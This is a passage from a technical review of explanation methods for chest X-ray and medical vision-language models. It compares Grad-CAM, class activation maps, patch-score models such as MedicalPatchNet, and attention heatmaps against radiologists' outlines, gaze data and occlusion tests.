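Disagreement over borders may also explain how Grad-CAM outscored the radiologists on consolidation. If two careful readers draw different edges around a hazy patch of lung, a large highlighted area in the right place can match one outline better than the other reader's outline does. Border disagreement affects the hit rate less, because readers need to agree only on the location. The benchmark radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings, including enlarged heart and collapsed lung.

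### Where the disease is and what the model used

Better outlines would remove these errors but leave a more basic problem. An outline records where a radiologist sees disease, whereas an explanation should describe what the model used. The two match only if the model uses the outlined area.

A correct heatmap for the network that relies on the portable machine's marker must miss the radiologists' outline of the heart. Making its heatmaps more faithful will therefore lower their score for matching that outline.

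A low score therefore has several possible causes. Saporta and colleagues describe three:

- The model uses a shortcut, and the heatmap correctly shows it.
- The model uses the disease, but the heatmap is wrong.
- The model uses a shortcut, and the heatmap is wrong too.

They conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell which of these explains a poor score. High scores are also ambiguous, because a method that always highlights the heart would score well on cardiomegaly.

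A model can also use legitimate evidence outside the outline. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a model that did the same would need the edges of the ribcage. Saporta and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which radiologists detect partly from the absence of normal lung tissue near the chest wall. For this reason, Lago and colleagues suggest a broader reference that includes surrounding structures as well as the lesion.

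The radiologists' own outlines, used as the human benchmark, scored higher than nearly every heatmap. But the radiologists were not trying to describe the network, so their outlines contain no information about it.

### A method with better overlap and less faithful heatmaps

Qiu's own method, PACE, shows that overlap and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. PACE multiplies a CAM heatmap by a second map, which shows how unusual each part of the X-ray is. A separate network makes the second map by comparing each patch with the patch in the same position on 1,000 other X-rays and measuring its distance from the closest match. That network was trained on about 520,000 X-rays without diagnosis labels. PACE therefore highlights places that look unusual and that the classifier uses as evidence of the disease.

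To measure faithfulness, Qiu ran an occlusion test on the classifier. The test divided each X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 cells, filled one cell at a time with the image's average brightness, and recorded the change in the diagnosis score. Qiu then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap. A correlation of 1 would mean the heatmap ranks the cells in the same order as the occlusion test, and 0 would mean the rankings are unrelated.

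| Heatmap | Boxes with an overlap of at least 0.1, ChestX-ray14 | Correlation with occlusion test, ChestX-ray14 | Correlation with occlusion test, CheXlocalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 52.7% | 0.223 | 0.238 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 | 0.197 |
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.154 | 0.139 |

PACE had the highest overlap on ChestX-ray14 and was the least faithful on both collections. It was also the least faithful with each of the other two networks that Qiu tested. This is expected, because its second map uses no information from the classifier. Qiu recommends CAM to readers who want to know why the model predicted a finding, and PACE to those who want to locate it.

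The second map would stay the same if someone replaced the classifier, so it cannot explain the classifier. Yet its boxes passed 50.4% of the time, averaged over the eight findings, compared with 48.4% for CAM and 53.3% for Grad-CAM.

PACE's advantage on overlap is fragile. About half of its lead over CAM disappeared when Qiu adjusted the cut-offs to make the boxes about the same size. With two other rules for turning a heatmap into a box, PACE passed only 42.0% and 44.0% of the time and scored below both comparison methods. Qiu also used the same boxes to make design choices and to score the method. When Qiu applied the finished method to CheXlocalize without adjustment, it scored higher than Grad-CAM but lower than CAM.

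The faithfulness result has weaknesses too. All the correlations are low, so even CAM's results match the occlusion test only loosely. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, warns that such tests are sensitive to the size of the hidden patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted diagnosis or the true one. Another test, which removes the hottest areas first, ranked Qiu's three methods inconsistently across networks.

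Qiu also cites Sadanandan and Behzadan as independent support, comparing Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.205 with a value of 0.209 in their paper. But the 0.209 appears to be the share of the heat that falls inside the radiologists' outlines, which measures plausibility, so the close match is probably a coincidence.

The order of the tests matters for the same reason. Lago and colleagues recommend checking consistency first, then plausibility, then faithfulness, so that weak explanations do not take up doctors' time. But they also describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A correct explanation of this classifier would fail the plausibility check and might never be tested for faithfulness.

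### Eye-tracking

Researchers can also record where radiologists look instead of asking them to draw. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used gaze recordings from five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays while dictating a report. They turned each reading into a map that gave more weight to longer looks, and compared heatmaps with the combined gaze of four readers.

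At first, a plain outline of the lungs and the area between them matched radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze did, with a correlation of 0.637 compared with 0.632 between one radiologist and the other four. Like a fixed box for the heart, the outline benefited because radiologists spend most of their time looking at the same central region.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays. The lung outline's score fell to −0.187. The best version of Grad-CAM scored 0.029, and another radiologist scored 0.028. They conclude that heatmaps can resemble radiologists' gaze as closely as other radiologists' gaze does. But both scores are close to zero, so a radiologist's gaze was only slightly more like that of the other radiologists than like the average. On a second corrected measure, where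 0.5 is chance, the radiologists scored 0.558 and Grad-CAM 0.529.

Gaze also measures something different from a heatmap. A radiologist looks at many areas to rule out disease. The best Grad-CAM version combined the heatmaps for all 14 labels with equal weight, including diseases the patient did not have, so it did not explain any one diagnosis. Like an outline, gaze is evidence about the radiologist and not about the model.

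### Planted signals

Researchers can avoid errors in the outlines by using simulated lesions, whose locations they know, as Lago and colleagues did in their synthetic breast X-rays. They compared Eigen-CAM, which highlights the main patterns in a network's internal maps, with Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records the effect on the output. Ablation-CAM overlapped the lesions much more and did better on tests of faithfulness. The two kinds of test may have agreed because the detector had little to use other than the lesion.

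Researchers who plant a lesion know where the disease is, but not whether the model relies on it, because a detector could learn to recognise some side effect of the simulation instead. To test whether an explanation is faithful, they need to plant a cue and make sure the model depends on it, as Hasić and colleagues did with printed hospital markers. A correct explanation would then highlight the markers, which lie outside any outline of the disease.

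Lago and colleagues describe a related check that applies the explanation method to a model with readable rules, such as a decision tree, and compares the explanation with those rules. A method that fails such tests is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but one that passes could still fail on a large network, which is much harder to explain than a short decision tree.

### Data without a picture

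Radiologists can't outline a laboratory result such as a creatinine value, so Lago and colleagues suggest using established medical knowledge as the reference instead. An explanation for heart disease is then plausible if it ranks blood pressure and cholesterol highly. The literature search for SMILE's genes used the same approach.

Medical knowledge of this kind applies to a disease rather than a particular patient. An explanation that ranked BNP first for every patient with suspected heart failure would always match the textbook, much as a fixed box matches every enlarged heart. A comparable control would swap importance scores between patients and check whether agreement with the reference fell. If it did not, the agreement would show only that the method had learned which variables usually matter.

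Experts can't provide a reference for how much each input to a multimodal model should contribute to its prediction, because the answer depends on the model. A radiologist can outline the woman's heart and a cardiologist can confirm that BNP is relevant, but neither can say how much of the 0.80 should come from the X-ray and how much from the blood test.

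## Patch scores and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Image-only models allow the most controlled comparison of built-in and post-hoc explanations, because researchers can train two networks with the same layers on the same X-rays and change only the part that produces the explanation. In multimodal models, a difference between the two could also come from how each combines its inputs.

### Scoring one patch at a time

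Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *MedicalPatchNet*. Their model, also called MedicalPatchNet, divides a 512 by 512 pixel chest X-ray into an 8 by 8 grid of patches. A standard image network, EfficientNetV2-S, processes each patch separately and scores it for each of 14 labels, such as an enlarged heart. Positive scores count towards the finding and negative scores against it. The model averages the 64 scores for each label and converts the average to a probability.

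Suppose that for the woman with the suspected enlarged heart, ten patches around the heart score 10 each, four score −2.6 each, and the remaining 50 score zero. The average is (100 − 10.4)/64 = 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80. The map of patch scores shows the complete last step of the calculation, much like the list of points in a simple scoring model, but how the network arrives at 10 for one patch remains hidden.

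Wienholt and colleagues trained MedicalPatchNet on 223,414 X-rays from CheXpert, then trained an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S on the same X-rays without dividing them into patches. On the ten findings that radiologists outlined in CheXlocalize, the average AUC was 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the ordinary network. On all 14 labels, the averages were 0.902 and 0.911. The supplement to their preprint, *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), repeats the experiment with a different network, ConvNeXt, and the averages differ by only 0.001. This is good evidence for Rudin's claim that an interpretable design need not reduce accuracy, at least for these findings.

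Pneumonia was the exception, with an AUC of 0.815 for patches 64 pixels wide and 0.906 for patches 256 pixels wide. Both figures are uncertain because only about 14 of the 668 test X-rays showed pneumonia. Larger patches may help because a hazy area that extends over much of a lung can be hard to recognise from one small patch. They also make the explanation coarser, with only four cells in the map at 256 pixels.

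Processing patches separately reduced performance more on everyday photographs than on chest X-rays, because the surroundings in a photograph help to identify an object. After the same amount of training, MedicalPatchNet detected 64% of the objects and the ordinary network detected 81%.

Other built-in designs did much worse on chest X-rays. Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, the prototype network that Rudin and her colleagues developed for photographs, and its average AUC was 0.502, about chance. PIP-Net, another prototype network, made usable predictions for only two of the 14 labels. Wienholt and colleagues suspect this is partly because the training methods assume each image has a single label, while a patient can have several findings at once. They used both networks' default settings, so careful adaptation might have helped.

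### Which map points to the disease

Wienholt and colleagues compared MedicalPatchNet's maps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM heatmaps from the ordinary network. They tested two versions of the patch map, one with the raw scores and one with the scores multiplied by the predicted probability.

| Map | Hit rate | Overlap score, patients with the finding | Overlap score, including false alarms and misses |
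|---|---|---|---|
| Patch scores, raw | 0.485 | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| Patch scores × probability | 0.471 | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.215 | 0.049 |

The radiologists' hit rate was 0.814, far above that of any map. Among the maps, MedicalPatchNet's had the highest hit rate but the lowest overlap for patients who had the finding. This may be partly because radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while a network may use only its edges.

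The raw map's lead in the first column depends on a few findings. It beat Grad-CAM on only four of ten, with its largest gains on collapsed lungs, lung lesions, and catheters and other devices. About ten of the test X-rays showed a collapsed lung and about 14 showed a lung lesion. The version multiplied by the probability beat Grad-CAM on nine of the ten findings, which is better evidence of a general advantage.

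The different hit rates of the two versions are surprising, because multiplying every score on an X-ray by the same positive number cannot move the highest point. Smoothing probably explains the difference. To make the map less blocky, the software can shift the X-ray by a few pixels, score the new patches, repeat this many times and average the maps. If it multiplies each shifted map by its own probability before averaging, the peak can move. A smoothed map also includes scores from patches that played no part in the original prediction, so it no longer shows exactly the calculation behind that prediction.

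MedicalPatchNet leads in the last column more because some of its maps are blank than because its maps are accurate. This measure gives a score of zero whenever a map highlights something on the X-ray of a patient without the finding. For collapsed lungs, Grad-CAM's overlap was 0.232 on the 10 X-rays that showed one and 0.004 on all 668. If Grad-CAM highlighted something on every X-ray, the overall figure would be about the same, since 0.232 × 10/668 = 0.0035. Patch scores can be low everywhere, so a cut-off can leave a healthy patient's map empty. Multiplying Grad-CAM heatmaps by the predicted probability could have a similar effect, but Wienholt and colleagues did not test this.

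The comparison also has the same weakness as the one between SMILE, LIME and SHAP, because the maps describe two separately trained networks. MedicalPatchNet cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the X-ray, which may force it to use evidence closer to the disease. Applying Grad-CAM to MedicalPatchNet would separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the network.

In one wrong diagnosis of a collapsed lung, all four methods, built-in and post-hoc, highlighted the chest tube, a device doctors use to treat the condition. Wienholt and colleagues conclude that the model had used the tube as a shortcut. MedicalPatchNet showed the course of the tube most clearly.

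### Why a class activation map adds up to the score

For many networks, Grad-CAM is close to an exact breakdown of the prediction, although it is usually classed as a post-hoc approximation. These networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each map in the last convolutional layer with its average, and a final layer that computes a weighted sum of these averages. EfficientNetV2-S normally ends this way, so an exact map also existed for the ordinary network in the comparison above.

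Let fₖ be the kth map in the last convolutional layer, N the number of cells in it, and wₖ its weight for the diagnosis. The score S, before the network converts it to a probability, is

S = b + w₁ × (average of f₁) + … + w_K × (average of f_K)

where K is the number of maps and b is a constant called the bias. An average is a sum over cells divided by N, and it makes no difference whether one adds up the cells or the maps first. We can therefore calculate a value for each cell,

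M(cell) = w₁f₁(cell) + … + w_K f_K(cell)

and rewrite the score as

S − b = average of M over all cells

M is the class activation map. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the map and derived this relationship, apart from the bias. *CheXNet* (2017) used class activation maps to show where a network detected signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays.

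Suppose a tiny network has two maps of two by two cells, with weights 0.9 and −0.4 and a bias of zero.

| Cell | First map | Second map | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1.8 − 0 = 1.8 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.8 − 0 = 1.8 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |

The network computes 0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, which is also the average of the last column. Grad-CAM weights the two maps by 0.9/4 and −0.4/4. Its four cells are 0.8, 0, 0.45 and 0.45, which add up to 1.7 instead of 1.4 only because Grad-CAM drops the evidence against the diagnosis in the top right cell.

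A developer can turn this map into a built-in explanation by having the network weight the maps within each cell before averaging, instead of after. *Explainable AI For COVID-19 CT Classifiers* (2021) describes this change and notes that the two forms of the final layer are mathematically equivalent. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) applies it to two common networks and calls the results self-explainable. The new map passes the stricter test for built-in explanations because the network uses it to compute the prediction. The old map fails because software computes it afterwards, even though both networks give the same predictions and the same map when they have the same weights.

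The reordering does make it convenient to shape the map during training. Djoumessi and Berens added a penalty that pushes weak cells towards zero, which made the maps sparser. On chest X-rays, a larger share of the highlighted area also fell inside radiologists' pneumonia boxes. In an occlusion test that removed the highest-ranked patches, the sparse maps did best on chest X-rays, but Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients did slightly better than the built-in maps on retinal photographs. Like Wienholt and colleagues, they applied the post-hoc methods to separately trained networks, so the test compares networks as well as explanations.

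### What each cell contains

A patch score depends only on the pixels in its patch, while a cell of a class activation map comes from the last convolutional layer and draws on a large part of the X-ray, often all of it, because every earlier layer combines neighbouring cells.

Suppose the tiny network relies on the portable machine's marker in the top right of the X-ray. The class activation map shows −1.2 there, which looks like evidence against an enlarged heart. When an engineer covers the marker, the four cells change from 3.2, −1.2, 1.8 and 1.8 to 0.2, −1.4, −0.6 and −0.6. Their average falls from 1.4 to −0.6, and the probability from 0.80 to 0.35. Both maps average exactly to their scores, but the marker affected the prediction mainly through the cells over the rest of the chest.

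In a model that scores four patches separately, covering the marker could change only the top right score, which would have to fall by 8 to lower the average by 2. If a blank patch scores about zero, the marker's patch must have scored about 8 and would have stood out on the map.

Soft-CAM has the same limitation as the ordinary class activation map because its networks also use a large area of the image for each cell. BagNet, an older design, avoids this by using only a small area for each cell. *This actually looks like that* (2024) tested a prototype version of BagNet on retinal scans by hiding everything except the patches the model had identified as its evidence. The AUC was 0.992 whether or not the other areas were hidden, which supports the claim that the selected patches were sufficient for the prediction.

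Scoring patches separately also rules out some legitimate reasoning. No patch one eighth as wide as the X-ray contains both the heart and the chest, so MedicalPatchNet cannot compare their widths as a radiologist would. It must detect an enlarged heart from local signs, such as the appearance of its edge. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of lung congestion, which often involves both an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs. They also warn that a shortcut affecting the whole image, such as the contrast settings of one manufacturer's machine, would raise all the patch scores, so the map could not locate it.

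They suggest extending the method to several modalities, which would show how much each one contributed. If the model simply averaged a score from the woman's blood results with the scores from her X-ray, the contributions would be exact, but the model would have the limits of late fusion.

### Testing whether heatmaps reveal wrong predictions

A doctor who sees a heatmap may want to know whether a particular prediction is wrong. The November 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network and a vision transformer at the original hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pair of an X-ray and a possible finding. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and site, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

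They summarised each heatmap with a measure they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

Software outlined the lungs and heart on each X-ray and drew a slightly larger region around them to represent the chest. If 84% of the heat falls in a region that covers 60% of the image, enrichment is 0.84/0.60 = 1.4. Heat spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image makes scores comparable between hospitals that leave different amounts of space around the chest.

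For the convolutional network, the median enrichment of Grad-CAM heatmaps was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong positive findings. A network that mistakes a shadow for a nodule usually uses a shadow in the chest, so its heatmap is concentrated there. Enrichment would also not reveal that MedicalPatchNet used a chest tube as a shortcut in its wrong diagnosis, because the tube lies mostly inside the chest.

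In their main test, Chapagai and colleagues examined whether enrichment helps detect errors beyond what the network's own confidence provides. They built an error detector from two measures of confidence: how far the output was from the decision threshold and how little it changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted the detector with and without enrichment on half of the test patients at the original hospital, then applied both versions to the other half and to the other sites. The table shows how much adding Grad-CAM enrichment changed the detector's AUC for positive findings.

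| Site | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | +0.002 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | −0.023 | +0.002 |

After allowing for chance variation, the largest gain compatible with these figures is the 0.011 mentioned earlier.

The losses in Hanoi came from a reversal in how heatmap concentration related to errors. At the original hospital, more concentrated heatmaps from the convolutional network accompanied slightly more errors at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was instead associated with correct findings, with an AUC of 0.618 for telling them from wrong ones. LIME and SHAP enrichment moved in the same direction as Grad-CAM's between the two sites, so the change was not specific to one method.

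Most of the reversal probably reflects which findings the network reported at each hospital. Suppose heatmaps for enlarged hearts are more concentrated than those for nodules. If the network is wrong more often about hearts at one hospital and about nodules at another, a concentrated heatmap will suggest a wrong finding at the first and a correct one at the second, even if concentration doesn't predict whether any individual heart or nodule finding is correct. Chapagai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at one finding and one site at a time. Enrichment did better than chance in 3 of 20 such comparisons for the convolutional network and in none of 23 for the vision transformer, while the distance from the threshold did so in 14 and 18, respectively.

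They also tried a simpler rule, keeping only half of the convolutional network's positive findings. In Hanoi, 56.6% of all its positive findings were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the half furthest from the threshold and 50.3% of the half with the most concentrated heatmaps. At the original hospital, 64.8% of the findings chosen by heatmap were wrong, slightly more than the 63.6% of all positive findings.

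Heatmaps helped more with missed findings, but only after local calibration. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labelled cases from each site, enrichment raised the AUC for missed findings. At Stanford, the gain was 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the vision transformer, and in Hanoi it was 0.024 for the convolutional network. They argue that a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to reset the decision thresholds.

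For the convolutional network, LIME's enrichment scores agreed only weakly with those of Grad-CAM and SHAP. Disagreement between heatmap methods might serve as a warning sign, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this.

### Exact maps and independent checks

An exact map can still be a poor check on the prediction it explains. A class activation map is computed from the same cells and weights as the score, so an error in them affects both. If the network scores a skin fold as the edge of a collapsed lung, the score will be too high and the map will correctly show high values along the fold. Adding up the map to recover the score confirms the arithmetic, but doesn't show whether the prediction is right. The same is true of MedicalPatchNet's patch scores.

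However, the map contains information that the score does not. Many arrangements of cells have the same average, so the position of the evidence could help to identify errors. For positive findings, Chapagai and colleagues found almost no correlation between enrichment and the distance from the threshold. Enrichment therefore added information beyond the network's confidence, but that information had little to do with whether the finding was correct.

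A radiologist who reads the map can provide a more independent check because she knows things the network doesn't. She might recognise a skin fold or a chest tube, for example. The check works best if the highlighted area is where the evidence came from, which favours patch scores over class activation maps.

### The missing test of built-in explanations

No published study appears to have tested whether a built-in explanation detects a chest X-ray model's errors better than the model's own confidence does. Chapagai and colleagues tested only post-hoc heatmaps, and Wienholt and colleagues compared locations but did not test whether the maps could separate right from wrong predictions. A study could calculate enrichment from MedicalPatchNet's patch scores, add it to the model's confidence and test the result at several hospitals, with Grad-CAM on the same network for comparison.

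The nearest evidence comes from tests of people rather than automatic detectors. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed online participants a prediction with either a Grad-CAM heatmap or BagNet's built-in patch map, and asked whether the prediction was correct. For photographs of birds, participants accepted 67.2% of wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 57.6% with BagNet. For everyday objects the order reversed, with 55.2% accepted for Grad-CAM and 64.4% for BagNet. Each test had 50 participants, mostly without training in machine learning, and the two methods explained different networks.

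In another test, participants saw four maps of one bird photograph, one for each of four possible species, and had to choose the species the model had predicted. BagNet adds up the evidence in each map and predicts the species with the highest total, so for this model participants only had to find the map with the strongest evidence. They identified the predicted species 50.4% of the time when the model was correct and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The maps were exact, but people could not easily compare their totals by eye.

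The closest medical study is Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, from the same group as Soft-CAM. Six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, with help from a BagNet model that was wrong by design on one image in four. On those images, adding the model's patch explanations to its predictions had no detectable effect on the doctors' accuracy. Each part of the study included only 15 such images, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

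The researchers also showed two clinicians 30 healthy images in which the model had confidently reported disease, with the most influential patches marked. Most of these patches contained real abnormalities of the kind diabetes causes, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, but they were too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

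## Attention maps in medical vision-language models

MedicalPatchNet processes each patch of an X-ray separately until its last step, so each patch has its own score. Vision-language models instead combine image patches with words through many layers and answer in text. A hospital could give such a model the X-ray of the woman with the suspected enlarged heart, ask "Is the heart enlarged?", and get a "yes" or a whole report. The model never computes a score for a single patch, so developers often offer its attention weights as the explanation.

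### How patches and words share layers

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model of the same name that writes chest X-ray reports. The model divides each X-ray into a 37 × 37 grid of patches, and an image encoder turns the 1,369 patches into latent codes. The words of the prompt also become codes, and all the codes form one sequence. Each layer then uses attention to update every code by adding a weighted sum of codes in the sequence, usually those before it. After the last layer, the model uses the last code in the sequence to choose the next word, adds that word to the sequence and repeats the process.

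A developer draws a heatmap by averaging the last word's attention weights on the image patches over several layers and colouring the X-ray accordingly. The weights look like a built-in explanation because the model uses them to compute its answer.

However, a patch can also influence the answer through other words. Suppose that in layer 5, the code for the word "heart" takes in information from the patches around the woman's heart. In layer 15, the last word gives the word "heart" a weight of 0.60 and those patches almost nothing. The heatmap would be nearly blank over the heart, although the answer depends on those patches. A patch with a large weight may also have little effect on the answer, or its code may by layer 15 contain information from elsewhere in the image. And since the weights always add up to one, software can draw a heatmap even when the model would give the same answer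 without the X-ray.

### Hiding 256 patches one at a time

In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan published an audit of attention heatmaps. They tested Google's medical model MedGemma-4B, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the chest X-ray model CheXagent and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. They also tested two versions of MedGemma they had fine-tuned to answer consistently when someone rewords a question.

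The first test compared the most attended patches with radiologists' boxes on 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. For the base MedGemma, coverage of the radiologists' boxes was 0.037. Coverage was higher, at 0.042 to 0.052, for boxes that were shifted, placed far away or given a random size.

The study then measured how much of each heatmap fell inside the CheXlocalize outlines. No heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its heat there. As a control, the study ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary X-ray classifiers. Both beat shuffled heatmaps on every measure, which shows that the measures can detect localisation. However, the classifiers did not always localise better than the vision-language models. One classifier had 20.9% of its heat inside the outlines and a hit rate of 37.5%, while the attention of the most heavily fine-tuned MedGemma reached 21.4% and 42.9%. The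 base MedGemma had a hit rate of only 7.2%, and Qwen3-VL had a hit rate of zero.

The third test was causal. MedGemma represents an X-ray as a 16 by 16 grid of patches. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each patch in turn with grey, recorded how far the model's margin in favour of its answer fell, and calculated the rank correlation between these falls and the attention weights. The table also shows how much of the attention and of the occlusion effect lay inside the radiologists' boxes.

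| Model | Correlation | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, the image patches that received more attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer. MedGemma relied on the diseased area more than its attention maps indicated, so a doctor who rejected its answer because of the heatmap could be wrong to do so. Qwen3-VL poses the opposite risk, because a fifth of its attention fell inside the boxes around the diseased area, but hiding them had little effect. LLaVA-RAD was the only model whose attention correlated positively with the effect of hiding patches, but it gave the same answer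 without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any effect for its attention to match.

All these correlations are small. A value of −0.098 means that attention accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking of patches. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, the base MedGemma's correlation was +0.061. It is safer to conclude that attention carries almost no information about which patches matter than that it systematically highlights the wrong ones.

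Post-hoc methods did no better, so replacing a built-in explanation with one of them would not have helped. On the base MedGemma, integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.276 with the absolute size of the occlusion effect, and raw attention had −0.263. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the results, had a correlation of +0.010 because the model barely responded to random hiding.

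Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report an occlusion correlation for the two classifiers, so their control does not cover the causal test. Qiu ran a similar test on another classifier and found a low but positive correlation of about 0.2 for Grad-CAM.

CheXagent's attention weights are not available, so its reliance on the marked region was tested by hiding the whole marked box and, for comparison, a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box reduced the margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random region did. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, which could be due to chance. The model evidently relies on the marked region in some collections, but not detectably in others.

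The audit also weakens a finding from Sadanandan and Behzadan's earlier paper, *PSF-Med* (2026). When a model changed its answer to a reworded question, 8.4% of its attention fell inside radiologists' boxes, compared with 14.2% when its answer stayed the same. The pair took this as a sign that the model had not attended to the relevant evidence, but warned that attention is an imperfect measure. If attention hardly tracks what drives the answer, the difference may have another cause.

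### What occlusion tests can miss

As in the remove-and-retrain benchmark, redundant evidence can hide what a model uses. If the model can recognise an enlarged heart from either edge, covering a patch on one edge changes nothing. When most patches have almost no effect, their ranking is largely noise, which pushes any correlation towards zero but would not alone make it consistently negative. Patches can also be so large that a small finding falls in the same patch as healthy tissue, and Sadanandan and Behzadan used an even coarser 8 by 8 grid for Qwen3-VL to save memory.

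The grey patches are also unnatural, as in other occlusion tests. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills, and none gave a positive correlation. CheXagent relied more strongly on the marked box in VinDr-CXR when they blurred it instead of greying it out.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, measured how covering part of an image in itself affects a model's answers. They took 452 cases in which a radiologist had marked a finding and asked several systems whether it was present. They then covered the marked region with a black rectangle. In separate runs, they covered an equal area in the far corner or at an anatomically matching position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. Two radiologists also read 100 of the cases with regions covered. The table shows the share of correct answers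 that changed.

| Who answered | Marked region | Matching region | Far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| One radiologist | 38.4% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Another radiologist | 13.3% | not tested | 0% |

If the far corner were the only control, nearly all of MedGemma's response would seem to come from hiding the finding. The mirrored region suggests that almost half of the response may come from covering part of the lungs or heart with a black rectangle. This second control can be too strict for diseases that affect both lungs, such as oedema (fluid in the lungs), because the mirrored rectangle then hides real evidence.

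The two radiologists differed almost threefold. With the area hidden, they could often still make the diagnosis from the rest of the image, so an unchanged answer does not prove that a reader ignored that area. The marked boxes are also imperfect. In a sample of 120, one radiologist judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and another judged that 47 did.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest using X-rays edited to remove the finding while preserving the rest of the image. This would avoid black rectangles, but any errors by the image generator would affect the test, as they do in latent shift.

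### Answers that do not need the X-ray

Swapping in another patient's X-ray tests a model without creating unnatural images. Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with one that had either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. A model that uses the finding should change its answer only in the second case.

When the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label, four of the eight systems changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers, compared with 18% to 26% when the new X-ray had the same label. These four systems were using the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray should have reversed them. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about equally often in both cases. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, said "yes" every time it gave an answer, so an attention heatmap could not show why it said "yes" for any particular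 patient.

The image-only classifier, a simple statistical model on top of a pretrained image encoder, responded most to opposite-label swaps (59.5%) but least to hiding the marked region (6.3%). A model can evidently depend strongly on an X-ray without depending on any one marked region. Swaps also have a weakness, because the new X-ray may differ in medical devices or other diseases. But the systems that used the image still used it when the researchers compared only X-rays taken from the same direction.

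Some benchmarks hardly require an image. Lotfinia and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma only the text of the questions. It scored 55.3% on all 2,548 questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4 (46.6%), which also received the X-rays. On the questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B, because it tends to answer "yes". On questions that needed the image, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B and 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

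High confidence does not show that an answer depends on the marked region. For every system that used the image, average confidence in correct answers was lower when hiding the region changed the answer than when it did not. The gap ranged from 1.8 points for Gemma-4-26B to 22.5 points for the image-only classifier.

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma gave the same answer as with the real X-ray 85.0% of the time, and the 4-billion-parameter version 66.4%. The larger model was also more consistent when they reworded the questions, changing its answer in 9.4% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the smaller one. Some of that consistency probably comes from ignoring the image.

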